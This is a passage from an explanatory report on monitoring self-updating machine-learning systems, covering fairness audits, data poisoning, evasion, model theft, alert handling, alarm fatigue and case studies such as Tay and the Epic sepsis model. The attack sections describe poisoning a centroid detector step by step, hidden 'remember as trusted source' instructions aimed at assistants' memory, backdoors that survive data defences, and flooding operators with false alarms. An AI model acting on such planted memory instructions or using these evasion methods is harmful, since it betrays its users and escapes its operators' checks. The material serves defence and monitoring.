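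A gap between groups can shrink because a model gets worse for one of them. The original pneumonia model's calibration became more equal between the sexes because it worsened for men and stayed stable for women. Updating helped men more, so the updated model had a larger gap in later years even though it was better calibrated. A hospital that looked only at the gap would have preferred the original model, so hospitals need to see each group's performance as well as the gap.

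The study was retrospective, so doctors didn't act on the predictions and no feedback loop could develop. The updates were also mild, since they adjusted the models' output probabilities without retraining the models.

*Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) shows that even a direct comparison with a frozen version can mislead. Suppose the frozen model detects 50% of cases in both groups, so its true gap is zero. In a sample, chance will make one group's rate slightly higher. Auditors usually ignore which group is ahead, so these differences don't cancel out, and the average measured gap is above zero. With 500 people in one group and 2,000 in the other, it is about 2 points. If an update creates a true gap of 5 points, chance inflates that gap by only 0.04 points. The audit therefore reports an average increase of about 3 points instead of 5. Averaging ten audits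 reduces the random variation but does not remove this error.

The choice of statistical method also affects what an audit concludes. In 2,000 simulated audits, Ceross and Zhu replaced one common way of calculating margins of error with another. Correct firm conclusions rose from 78 to 376, but wrong ones also rose, from 3 to 43. Of those 43, 13 reported a reduction in unfairness that had not happened.

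### Runtime fairness monitors

A runtime fairness monitor reads each decision as the system makes it and updates an estimate of a chosen fairness measure. In *FairMon*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) present a tool that lets users write the measure as a conditional probability, such as the probability that a customer is flagged, given that they belong to a certain group. They suggest that such monitoring could support the human oversight that the EU AI Act requires.

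Monitors for unequal treatment give statistical guarantees. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) describes monitors that estimate the gap between groups in the observed decisions, with bounds on the error. A self-updating system needs more because its behaviour changes during the measurement. Ceross and Zhu describe a monitor by Henzinger and colleagues that bounds the current gap in a changing system, but someone has to supply the rule for how the system's decisions change the groups. They also describe a method by Chugg and colleagues that corrects for uneven sampling and limits false alarms however often an operator checks.

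Even with a statistical guarantee, an estimate is imprecise when a group has few reviewed cases. With 128 reviewed flags from a group, a simple 95% guarantee based on Hoeffding's inequality has a margin of error of 12 percentage points either way, and a sequential test would have a wider one.

Evidence from live use is scarce. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) used CUSUM to track sensitivity in simulated batches of 1,000 cases and detected lasting declines quickly. *KAISEN* (2026) applies CUSUM to gaps between groups of patients, but describes this as an initial probe, not a validated clinical tool.

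### How long detection takes for a small group

The small group in the bank example accounts for four of the 200 flags that staff review each day, or 2%. If 80% of the group's flags are wrong, compared with 70% for everyone else, the bank needs about 129 of the group's cases, which take about 32 days to collect, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a one-sided test at the 5% level. It would conclude that the group fares worse if at least 100 of the 129 flags were wrong. For the other customers, who supply 196 cases a day, the bank could detect a rise from 70% to 80% in less than a day.

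The monitor refits itself about 32 times during those 32 days, so the test measures an average over many versions, with roughly four of the group's cases from each. If the gap opened only on day 21, the average error rate over the period would be about 74%, and the test would probably miss the gap.

Smaller gaps take much longer to detect. A gap of five points instead of ten requires about 520 cases, or 130 days. Testing more groups also adds time. If the bank tests 20 groups of this size for a ten-point gap and wants to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, it needs about 273 cases from each group, or 68 days.

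### Ways to shorten the delay

The most effective remedy is usually oversampling. The monitor flags about 100 of the group's payments a day, and staff could review 40 of them instead of four, which would still leave time for 160 reviews of other customers' flags. They would then have 129 cases in just over three days. But staff would be examining the finances of more members of the group, and would find more fraud there simply because they looked harder. When the bank estimates overall fraud, it must give these cases less weight, for the same reason that Ensign and colleagues discard discoveries from heavily patrolled areas.

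A longer window requires no extra reviews. In 90 days the bank would collect 360 cases, enough to detect a gap of about six points. But the result would be an average over 90 versions, so a longer window is better at detecting a persistent gap than a recent one. The bank could instead update the system less often, so more of the cases come from the same version.

Flag rates can provide an early warning. If the monitor normally flags 100 of the group's payments a day and suddenly flags 150, the bank can see the change that day without labels. It can't tell from the increase whether the extra flags are wrong, but it can assign reviewers to check them.

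Detecting unequal treatment requires knowing who belongs to the group, and a bank may have no record of its customers' ethnicity or religion. It could infer membership from names and addresses, but even a fairly accurate method does badly with small groups. Suppose the method identifies 90% of members and wrongly includes 2% of other customers. Of the 200 flags reviewed each day, it would assign about 3.6 to the group correctly and 3.9 incorrectly. More than half the supposed members would be outsiders, so the group's measured error rate would be about 75% instead of 80%. Detecting the smaller difference would take about 75 days, more than twice as long as with accurate records.

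Inferring group membership also threatens customers' privacy. The bank would create sensitive records about people who never disclosed the information, some of them wrong, and someone could steal the records or use them to discriminate. The bank can reduce the risk by inferring membership only for reviewed payments, keeping the results away from staff who make decisions about customers, and deleting them after counting. Asking a sample of customers to state their group voluntarily avoids secret guesses and is probably more accurate. However, those who agree may differ from those who refuse, and a small group would again supply few cases.

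## Detecting attacks on a system that learns from its inputs

The checks described so far assume that nobody is manipulating the data. A self-updating system gives people a reason to do so, because the cases it receives affect how it later behaves. The bank's payment monitor, for example, learns from the payments of every customer, including criminals.

### Poisoning, deceptive inputs, theft and drift

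In data poisoning, an attacker inserts or alters training data to change what a system learns. The US standards agency NIST (2025) places such attacks in the training stage. Unlike a locked system, which finishes training before release, a self-updating system keeps training throughout its use.

A deceptive input, or evasion attack, makes a model give a wrong answer without changing the model. In the second half of 2020, a US identity-checking service recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, some by people using masks or deepfakes. Model theft, or model extraction, means working out how a model behaves, often from its answers to many queries. It can help an attacker create deceptive inputs. According to NIST, researchers got past a commercial email filter by first training an imitation of it. Ordinary drift is change that nobody causes in order to influence the system.

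| | Deliberate | Changes the model | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Yes | Yes | Criminals make harmless payments of an unusual kind so that later thefts of that kind look normal |
| Deceptive input | Yes | Not by itself | A thief keeps a purchase close to the cardholder's usual amount |
| Model theft | Yes | No | Criminals make test payments to find out what the bank blocks |
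| Ordinary drift | No | Only if the system learns from it | Customers shop more in December |

These categories overlap in a system that updates itself. The nightly refit treats missed frauds as ordinary payments, so an input that deceives the system also slightly poisons its training data, whether or not the thief intended that.

### How much influence a supplier of data has

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies a simple detector that learns without labels. The detector keeps a running average, called the centre, of the cases it accepts, and flags any case further than a distance r from the centre. An attacker who can only add data can supply cases just inside this limit, each of which moves the centre slightly towards the case the attacker wants accepted.

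Suppose the centre is 50, r is 10, and the attacker wants a reading of 80 to pass. The centre has to move to 70. If each new case has a weight of 1/1,000, it can move the centre by at most 10/1,000, or 0.01, so 2,000 added cases are enough if no honest ones arrive in the meantime. A detector that gives equal weight to everything it has ever seen is harder to move. If it starts with 1,000 cases, the attacker needs about

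1,000 × (e² − 1) ≈ 6,400

added cases. But honest changes also have less and less effect on such a detector, so it gradually stops adapting.

A group of criminals can affect a bank's monitor while making a small share of the bank's payments, because they only need to influence how it scores one kind of payment. Suppose the bank handles a million payments a day, and honest customers make 100 of that kind. If the criminals add 200, they supply 0.02% of all payments but two-thirds of that kind.

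### Why missing labels hide the attack

NIST notes that poisoning which degrades a model's overall performance usually shows up in measures such as precision and recall, but the bank can't measure recall directly. Suppose poisoning reduces the number of frauds the monitor catches each day from 400 to 350, out of 1,000. In a random sample of 1,000 unflagged payments, staff would expect to find 0.65 frauds instead of 0.60. Among the 200 flags they review each day, they would find about 14 frauds instead of 16, and they would need roughly three weeks to distinguish that drop from chance. Even then, the number might have dropped because criminals attempted fewer frauds.

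One advantage of an unsupervised system is that it has no labels for an attacker to falsify. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, measured the effect of false labels on models that learn continuously from network traffic. When they falsified 40% of the training labels, one model's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 19.1%. Two others stayed at 94.2%, but a model can get that accuracy by putting every case in the larger class, and their other scores match that explanation exactly.

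Altering the data but not the labels had less consistent effects. One model's accuracy fell from 89.4% to 60.7%, while another's rose from 94.2% to 98.1%. These results come from single runs on one dataset, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems.

### Tay

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations with users. Some users sent it racist and sexist messages, and Tay began posting similar ones. Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours, by which time it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, and blamed a coordinated attack by a group of users. A week later, the company accidentally put Tay back online during testing and had to remove it again.

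Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a familiar but not clear-cut example of data poisoning. Many of its offensive tweets came from users telling it to repeat what they wrote, and outsiders don't know whether Tay learned to do this or Microsoft built it in. If Microsoft built it in, those tweets were responses to deceptive inputs, and a chatbot that doesn't learn from its inputs would have posted them too. Other tweets, including one that denied the Holocaust, did not come from that instruction.

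### Corrupted memory in AI assistants

More recent attempts target the notes that AI assistants keep between conversations. In a 60-day review of links in emails, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different instructions aimed at assistants' memory, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. The companies had hidden the instructions behind buttons that offered to summarise a web page. Clicking the button also told the assistant, without the user's knowledge, to remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses promoting themselves. Anyone can get ready-made tools for doing the same.

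These figures count attempts. Microsoft says their effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases nobody could reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Attackers have done better in experiments. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) cites success rates of up to about 99.8% for getting harmful entries into AI agents' memory, although such entries do not always change what an agent does.

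Checking each memory entry as the agent writes it catches only some attacks. *MemPoison* (2026) found that existing defences can often stop openly harmful entries. They let through fragments that look plausible separately but mislead the agent when it retrieves them together, and entries that do nothing until some ordinary event makes them relevant. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that defences against hidden instructions only partly protect memory, and *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes work on dedicated defences as limited.

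### Recording where data came from

Data provenance is a record of where each piece of data came from and what happened to it. For each payment, the bank would store the account, the shop and the versions of the monitor that learned from it. The record takes storage but hardly slows adaptation. If the bank finds out that a shop has been helping criminals for 20 days, it can restore the version from before that period and refit it on the payments since then, leaving out the shop's. Without the record, it would have to discard all 20 days of data, including the honest changes.

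An AI agent can accidentally lose track of where information came from. If it saves a summary of a web page in its own words, the note looks like the agent's own work. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* proposes that a separate, trusted program record the original source, and that this record determine what the agent may do with the note, however often the agent rewrites it. The agent might then use a note from an unknown website to answer a question, but never to authorise a payment. This also limits what the agent can do with useful information from unknown sources, at least until somebody approves it.

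Provenance also helps after an incident. *MemAudit* (2026) covers ways to search an agent's memory for the entries that caused harmful behaviour, so that an operator can delete only those.

### Limiting the influence of one source

Suppose an attacker supplies a share ν of the cases that reach the simple detector described above, and the honest cases still average 50. The attacker's cases pull the centre outwards in proportion to νr. The honest ones pull it back in proportion to (1 − ν)d, where d is the distance it has already moved. The two balance when

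d = r × ν / (1 − ν)

An attacker who controls 10% of the data can therefore move the centre by only about 1.1, however long the attack lasts. To move it by 20, the attacker would need to control two-thirds of the data.

This calculation assumes that the detector learns from every honest case. If it learns only from cases it accepts, it may reject honest cases once its centre has moved, so fewer of them pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore also analyse a limit on false alarms, which an operator can enforce by pausing updates when false alarms exceed it. Their experiments with real web traffic and attacks closely matched the theoretical bounds.

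The bank would have to apply such a limit within each kind of payment, because the criminals in the earlier example supply two-thirds of one kind. It would also have to treat linked accounts as one source, or the criminals could avoid the limit by opening more accounts. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) adds that most standard defences assume a small poisoned share and so don't suit systems that learn in stages. The poisoned share of one night's data can be much larger than that of a year's data.

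Limiting the share of training data that any one source can supply slows adaptation to honest sources that grow quickly. With a limit of 1% per shop, a popular new retailer with 5% of payments would have about four-fifths of them left out of training.

### Holding new data before learning from it

If the bank waits before it learns from new payments, it has time to remove the bad ones. In the earlier example, customers report 60% of frauds within 30 days, so a 30-day hold would keep 600 of each day's 1,000 frauds out of the refit. But the monitor would always be a month behind, and December's gift purchases would look unusual until January.

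Holding data back from retraining works less well against deliberate poisoning. When criminals move their own money between their accounts, there is no victim to report the payments. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that if labels arrive after the hold ends, poisoned data can enter retraining before anyone detects it.

The bank can use the waiting time to clean the data. NIST describes a method that trains several models on different parts of an unlabelled dataset and removes the cases that most of them flag as abnormal. This also removes some legitimate cases of new kinds, which the monitor needs in order to adapt.

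*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents. New memory entries stay untrusted until the surrounding software promotes them to a fixed format with little authority. As a result, agents lose some of the flexibility of free-form notes.

### Testing each update for harm

An update gate can reject a version that has learned something harmful if its tests cover the harm. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) describes attempts to poison a continuously trained detector with data that moved gradually towards the attack. With an artificial signal, smaller manipulations succeeded, but larger ones always set off an alert, either on the poisoned data or on a clean sample the researchers had kept for validation. A clean test set can therefore limit the damage without preventing all of it.

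Tests are much weaker against backdoors, which make a model go wrong only when a case contains a certain pattern. If the test set doesn't contain the pattern, the model will seem normal. Checking the training data isn't always enough either. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that survived 11 defences applied to the training data, including having another model paraphrase every example. It recommends auditing the trained model as well.

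The bank should also test what a defence does when there is no attack. Nwokoye and colleagues tested a defence that adds an attacked copy of each case to the training data. When every label had been falsified, it raised one model's accuracy from 5.5% to 90.6%. When there was no attack, it cut the same model's accuracy from 93.6% to 11.2%. This is probably because the defence itself falsifies labels. With only two classes, that corrects labels that were already false but also corrupts true ones.

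Thorough tests delay each update, as trial runs do.

### Comparing with a reference version

A frozen version can't learn from poisoned data that arrives later, so slow manipulation makes the current version differ from it more and more. A comparison with last night's version would miss this, for the same reason that moving baselines miss gradual drift. The bank could list the payments that only the frozen version flags and check where they come from. If most of them involve accounts opened in the same week, the bank should investigate.

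Running two detectors together can also make poisoning harder. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) tested detectors that analyse sequences of sensor readings. Longer sequences made the detectors harder to poison but lowered their detection score by 2–4%. A pair of detectors, one using a short sequence and the other a long one, was harder to poison than each detector alone when either could raise an alert. Lowering the alert threshold also helped, but setting it too low would cause false alarms.

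The bank could use its reference version in the same way and review whatever either version flags. The reference version would then keep flagging honest new habits until the bank approved a newer one.

### Protecting the logs and the monitor

An attacker who can edit the logs can remove the evidence, so the bank should keep them on a separate system where the monitor's software can add entries but not change them. The training text *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems* recommends cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if a file changes. A hash can show that someone has replaced the approved model with another, but not that the approved model learned from poisoned data.

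A drift detector can also be attacked, especially if it learns from the same data as the main model. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tested attacks that had to get malware past both a classifier and a drift detector, which sends the most unusual files to human analysts. In one design, larger changes to a file fooled the classifier more often but also made the drift detector rate the file as more unusual. Other designs were easier to fool. This is a reason to choose a drift detector that works differently from the main model, and not to retrain both automatically on the same data.

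Some drift detectors also have blind spots that more data won't remove. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) prove in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* that a detector which compares two neighbouring periods of equal length misses any change that repeats with that length. This can be useful for filtering out normal cycles. On a water network, comparing one-week periods filtered out the weekly cycle of demand, and the detector mainly picked up a leak. But an attacker could hide a change by making it repeat weekly. Combining detectors with different periods or a different kind of baseline reduces the blind spot but produces more alerts about normal cycles.

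Attackers can also overload the people who respond to alarms. Kloft and Laskov mention an attack that sends so much nonsense data that the false alarms lead the operator to turn the system off. The bank's monitor always flags 5,000 payments, so 2,500 harmless but very unusual ones could displace half of the payments it would otherwise flag. The bank could treat a burst of payments from linked accounts as a single case and use the freed places to flag other payments.

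### Slow manipulation that resembles natural change

Suppose that transfers of about 900 euros to new recipients rise from 100 to 400 a day over six months. The extra 300 may come from students paying deposits to new landlords, or from criminals moving money between accounts they control so that later thefts of this kind will look normal. If the two kinds of payment match in every detail the bank records, no test of those records can distinguish them, just as none could reveal the monitor's recall without labels.

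Drift alarms don't reliably reveal such attacks. In experiments by Nwokoye and colleagues, falsifying 40% of the labels raised the number of alarms from 0 to 15 for one model, lowered it from 13 to 3 for another and left it at 13 for a third. An operator who saw only the number of alarms could not have told whether an attack was under way. In one run where the data were altered instead of the labels, only one of 24 alarms coincided with a poisoned case. Alarms at random moments should have coincided with more, since 40% of the cases were poisoned, so the measure of overlap may be unreliable.

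Statistical methods can still limit the damage without identifying the cause. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose and Lessard (2025) calculate upper bounds on the harm from an attacker who watches a system learn and adapts to it, and use the bounds to design more robust learning methods. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) distinguishes attackers who can poison only a fixed number of training rounds from those who can continue for as long as the system runs. Later honest data can dilute the effect of a fixed number of poisoned rounds, but not necessarily the effect of continuing attacks. Limiting how fast a system changes also delays its response to real students.

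To find the cause, the bank needs evidence from outside the payment records. It could check whether the recipients own rental property, whether rents have risen, whether other banks see the same increase, and whether many of the accounts share a device or were opened with forged identity documents. Phoning the account holders is less useful, because criminals will confirm their own payments. In a factory or waterworks, an engineer can make a physical check that doesn't depend on the sensors, such as measuring the water level by hand. NIST describes attackers who imitate faulty sensor readings while a detector is retraining, so that it later misses a real attack.

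The bank could also experiment by secretly applying a stricter limit to a random half of the accounts. Most students would still have to pay the same deposit, so if payments from those accounts soon shrank to just below the new limit, someone would probably be testing the monitor. This works only if attackers can notice the limit, for example because the bank blocks payments above it. Even then, some honest customers might also try again with smaller amounts.

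The bank can stop the monitor learning from these transfers, while still scoring them, before it knows whether the students are real. If they are, the main drawback is that up to 300 honest payments a day may still take up some of the 5,000 flags.

### Signals that should go to security staff

A general rise in drift or error should normally go first to the people who maintain the model. Security staff should receive signals that suggest intent or tampering:

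| Signal | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| New or linked accounts supply much of one kind of case | Someone may be poisoning the data |
| The monitor starts to miss one type of planted fraud while the rest of its results stay normal | Someone may have targeted that type |
| An account makes many small variations of the same payment | Someone may be trying to learn the model's limits |
| A model file doesn't match its hash, or a log has gaps | Someone may have replaced the model or removed evidence |
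| Someone changes alert limits or training data without approval | An insider or a stolen account may be involved |
| Links to AI assistants contain phrases such as "remember" or "trusted source" | Someone may be trying to corrupt an assistant's memory |

Microsoft recommends searching emails and chat messages for links of that last type. Most of these signals also have innocent explanations, such as a failed disk or a new shop, so security staff need the provenance records to investigate them. They may have to gather evidence from several tools, since Naveed and colleagues found no source in their review that monitored an entire production system, from incoming data to the decisions people make with the results. *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems* advises organisations to handle AI incidents through their existing security response team and to prepare instructions for likely cases,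 including when to take a model offline or switch to a safe backup.

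## Getting an alert to a person who can act on it

A correct alert leads to a repair only if someone receives it, believes it, finds the cause and has the authority to act. Naveed and colleagues found that detecting and reporting problems is now largely automated, while investigating and responding to them still depends heavily on people. Most research on how people respond to alerts comes from hospitals and vehicles, where alerts are usually about a patient or a hazard rather than a fault in the software.

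### Alerts about the world and alerts about the system

A hospital computer may warn staff that a patient could have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, or that the sepsis model's error rate has risen. The first alert is about the world and the second is about the system. Hospital staff use "alert" or "alarm" for warnings about patients, which correspond to the bank's flags.

This difference limits what the bank can learn from hospitals. A nurse can check an alarm by looking at the patient, whereas an engineer may need weeks of labels to find out whether precision has dropped. Nurses also hear far more alarms than engineers receive. But people probably react to false alarms in the same basic way in any job. *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) cites psychology experiments in which people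 who heard many false alarms quickly learned to ignore alarms or respond more slowly. An engineer who has investigated 50 false drift alerts has the same reason to doubt the next one.

When a model raises alerts about the world, how often people act on them is also evidence about the model. If doctors used to act on one sepsis alert in five and now act on one in twenty, somebody should check the model.

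### The steps from limit to action

Suppose that at 2 a.m. a software update stops one of the bank's data feeds from recording whether a payment's recipient is new. Without that information, the payment monitor catches 300 frauds a day instead of 400. The bank checks its feeds for missing data every hour and waits for a second check to confirm a problem. The table shows who might be responsible for each step, with plausible delays.

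| Step | Owner | Delay | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit crossed | Team that maintains the model | Up to 60 minutes | The limit is too loose, or someone copied it from another system |
| Grouping and ranking | Team that runs the monitoring software | 60 minutes for confirmation | A serious alert ends up below trivial ones |
| Delivery | Same team | 1 minute | The message goes to a shared mailbox or someone off duty |
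| Acknowledgement | Engineer on duty | 10 minutes | The engineer silences the alert without investigating |
| Diagnosis | Engineer on duty, with the data team | 40 minutes | Nobody recorded what changed |
| Decision | Named manager | 20 minutes | Nobody on duty has the authority |
| Action | Operations staff | 10 minutes | Nobody has tested the rollback |

The delays total about three hours and 20 minutes, during which the monitor misses about 14 additional frauds. More than half of that time passes before anyone knows about the problem.

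Most of these failures occur when one person or team hands over to another. A message can reach people who don't treat it as an alert, as happened at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012. An engineer can also find the cause and then wait until morning for a manager. The bank should decide in advance who may order a rollback at 4 a.m., and who handles any legal duty to suspend the system or report the fault. *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems* recommends a response team that includes legal and communications staff as well as engineers.

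People can fail to stop a machine even when stopping it is easy. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man who got caught at the bottom of an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes, and a few tried to help, but nobody pressed the marked stop button until a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. Staff need to practise rolling back a model because, unlike pressing that button, it requires permission and expertise.

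### One real fault among 360 false alarms

Suppose the bank has 50 monitors, each tracking one quantity, such as the share of missing data in a feed. Each monitor runs a check every hour, and each check has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm. That makes 50 × 24 = 1,200 checks and, on average, 12 false alarms a day, or 360 in a 30-day month. If one real fault occurs each month and triggers one alert, about one alert in 360 is real, so an engineer who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99.7% of the time.

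Requiring two alarms in a row before alerting anyone greatly reduces false alerts if false alarms at successive checks are independent. The chance of two false alarms in a row is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, so the bank would get 0.12 false alerts a day, or 3.6 a month. More than one alert in five would be real.

Waiting for the next check to confirm an alarm delays the alert by an hour if the fault is obvious. If the fault crosses the limit at only half of the checks, the average wait rises from two checks to six, so the alert comes four hours later. False alarms are also rarely independent. If each check covers the last 24 hours of data, consecutive checks share 23 hours, and the same odd payments can trigger both. If half of the false alarms persist to the next check, six a day remain. The bank can avoid both problems by confirming an alarm with different evidence, such as a direct test of the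 data feed, instead of waiting.

Grouping combines related alarms into one message, but it does little to reduce messages from unrelated false alarms. If the bank combines all the alarms from each hour, the number of messages falls only from 12 a day to about 9.5, because most hours with a false alarm have only one. A daily summary would reduce this to one message, but staff would learn of a real fault 12 hours late on average and would still have 12 alarms to investigate.

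Grouping helps much more when one fault triggers many alarms. A broken feed might set off 20 monitors every hour, and one message about the feed is easier to understand than 20 about its effects. Group size also helps rank alerts. Five or more of the 50 monitors would raise an alarm in the same hour by chance only about once in nine or ten months, so such a group should go to the top of the list immediately. This calculation again assumes that the monitors are independent, but monitors that read the same data can all raise a false alarm together.

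### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Alarm fatigue means that people respond slowly to alarms, or not at all, because so many earlier ones needed no response. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the patient monitors in five intensive care units at a US hospital for 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms for 461 patients, and staff were exposed to 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms that had signalled an abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false.

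Many true alarms needed no treatment. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast heart rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat. The hospital had also added to the noise by turning on sound for several alarms that the manufacturer had set as silent messages, including the one for atrial fibrillation.

Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours to measure how they responded to alarms. In intensive care, 87% of the alarms about patients' conditions needed no action, and on an ordinary ward 99% needed none. When no clinician was in the room, nurses took a median of 3.3 minutes to respond to a potentially critical alarm in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward. Nurses took longer to respond when a patient had produced more unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours.

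Alarm fatigue would explain this result, but so would workload, since patients with many alarms may also need more care. The sample was too small to separate the two. The nurses also knew about the cameras, and four said they had responded faster because of them.

The team later filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children. Only 50 of 11,745 alarms needed action, and the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes, according to *These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms* in Becker's Hospital Review. But nurses took 1.2 minutes when the alarm was for a lethal heart rhythm, HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports, so they were apparently judging which alarms mattered rather than ignoring them all.

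Response time also rose by 15% with each hour of a nurse's shift. If that increase compounds, nurses take about three times as long to respond after eight hours. Fading vigilance is a likely cause, though nurses may also wait longer because they know their patients better by then.

*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites a study in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug interaction warnings, depending on the health system. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* notes that a doctor may have good reasons to override a warning, such as a known exception or a duplicate message, so an override isn't proof of alert fatigue. Managers therefore need to know why staff dismiss alerts, as well as how often.

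Some alerts do more good than harm. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found positive effects in 14 studies of alerts, mostly negative effects in 30 and mixed effects in four. Reducing the number of alerts can help. One medical centre found that 92% of its alerts were clinically insignificant, and a redesign cut the number of alerts by 75% and made them more acceptable to staff. But the evidence that remedies such as ranking alerts by severity are feasible comes from single-site studies, according to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*.

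### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic, a company that supplies patient-record software, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. At the threshold examined, the model would have raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18%, yet missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. About one in eight of the stays with alerts involved sepsis. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time, so even its correct alerts often added little.

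Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes to define sepsis, which the team considered imprecise. Later tests mostly supported the lower figure. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with 922,754 cases and got an AUC of 0.65. But results varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83.

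Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. The new version's results may be slightly too favourable, because an alert can prompt a doctor to order tests and antibiotics, which were part of the study's definition of sepsis. However, sepsis rates did not rise after the new version was introduced.

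The new version still produces many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff who checked every score above the threshold would have to check 21 to 35 to find one case beginning within the next 12 hours. In a simulation, silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but precision remained low.

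The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 in one health system and 37 in another. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore get far too many alerts or miss most cases. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that health systems commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients. Hospital staff had received alerts from the original model for years before outside researchers published evidence that it performed poorly. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using that version.

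### What the message should contain

The nurses whom Bonafide and colleagues filmed in 2012 and 2013 got text messages on their phones that gave only a room number and the word "monitor". A nurse couldn't tell from the message whether a child's heart rhythm had changed or a sensor had come loose. A useful alert gives the recipient enough information to decide how urgent it is and what to do first. For the broken feed, the bank might send this:

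> **Payment monitor: data on new recipients has been missing since 02:00.** It is missing from 100% of payments, compared with under 1% normally. Two checks confirmed this, and 19 other monitors are affected. The likely cause is a software update at 01:55. The model version has not changed. The estimated effect is 4 more missed frauds an hour. You can roll back the update without further approval (instructions attached). If you don't respond by 04:15, the duty manager will get this message.

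The normal value shows how large the change is, and the start time helps the engineer look for a cause. If the system updates itself, the engineer also needs the model version to tell whether last night's refit could be the cause. The estimated effect must come from earlier tests, such as planted frauds, because nobody can count missed frauds overnight. If the bank has no estimate, the message should say that the effect is unknown.

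An alert's timing and relevance also matter. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), clinicians said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record for another purpose. One wanted a single alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back, which is a form of grouping.

### Automation bias and complacency

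People learn to ignore alerts when false alarms are frequent, but they can also stop checking for themselves when a system is reliable. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system and examine the evidence less, can lead people to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because the system raised no alert. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites a study of London police using live facial recognition, in which officers judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. Green also cites research in which the bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output.

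A closely related problem is automation complacency, where people pay too little attention to a system because it seldom fails. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports that researchers have found it in air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial monitoring, and that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail.

After the bank cuts its false alerts from 12 a day to one every eight days, staff may take a screen with no alerts as proof that all is well, when the alert system could be broken. One remedy is to plant a harmless fault every month without telling the people on duty, and time each step until somebody acts. Each planted fault adds a false alarm, but it tests whether the alert arrives and gives staff practice in responding.

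### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and video.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
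| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software repeatedly changes its classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, without alerting the operator |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
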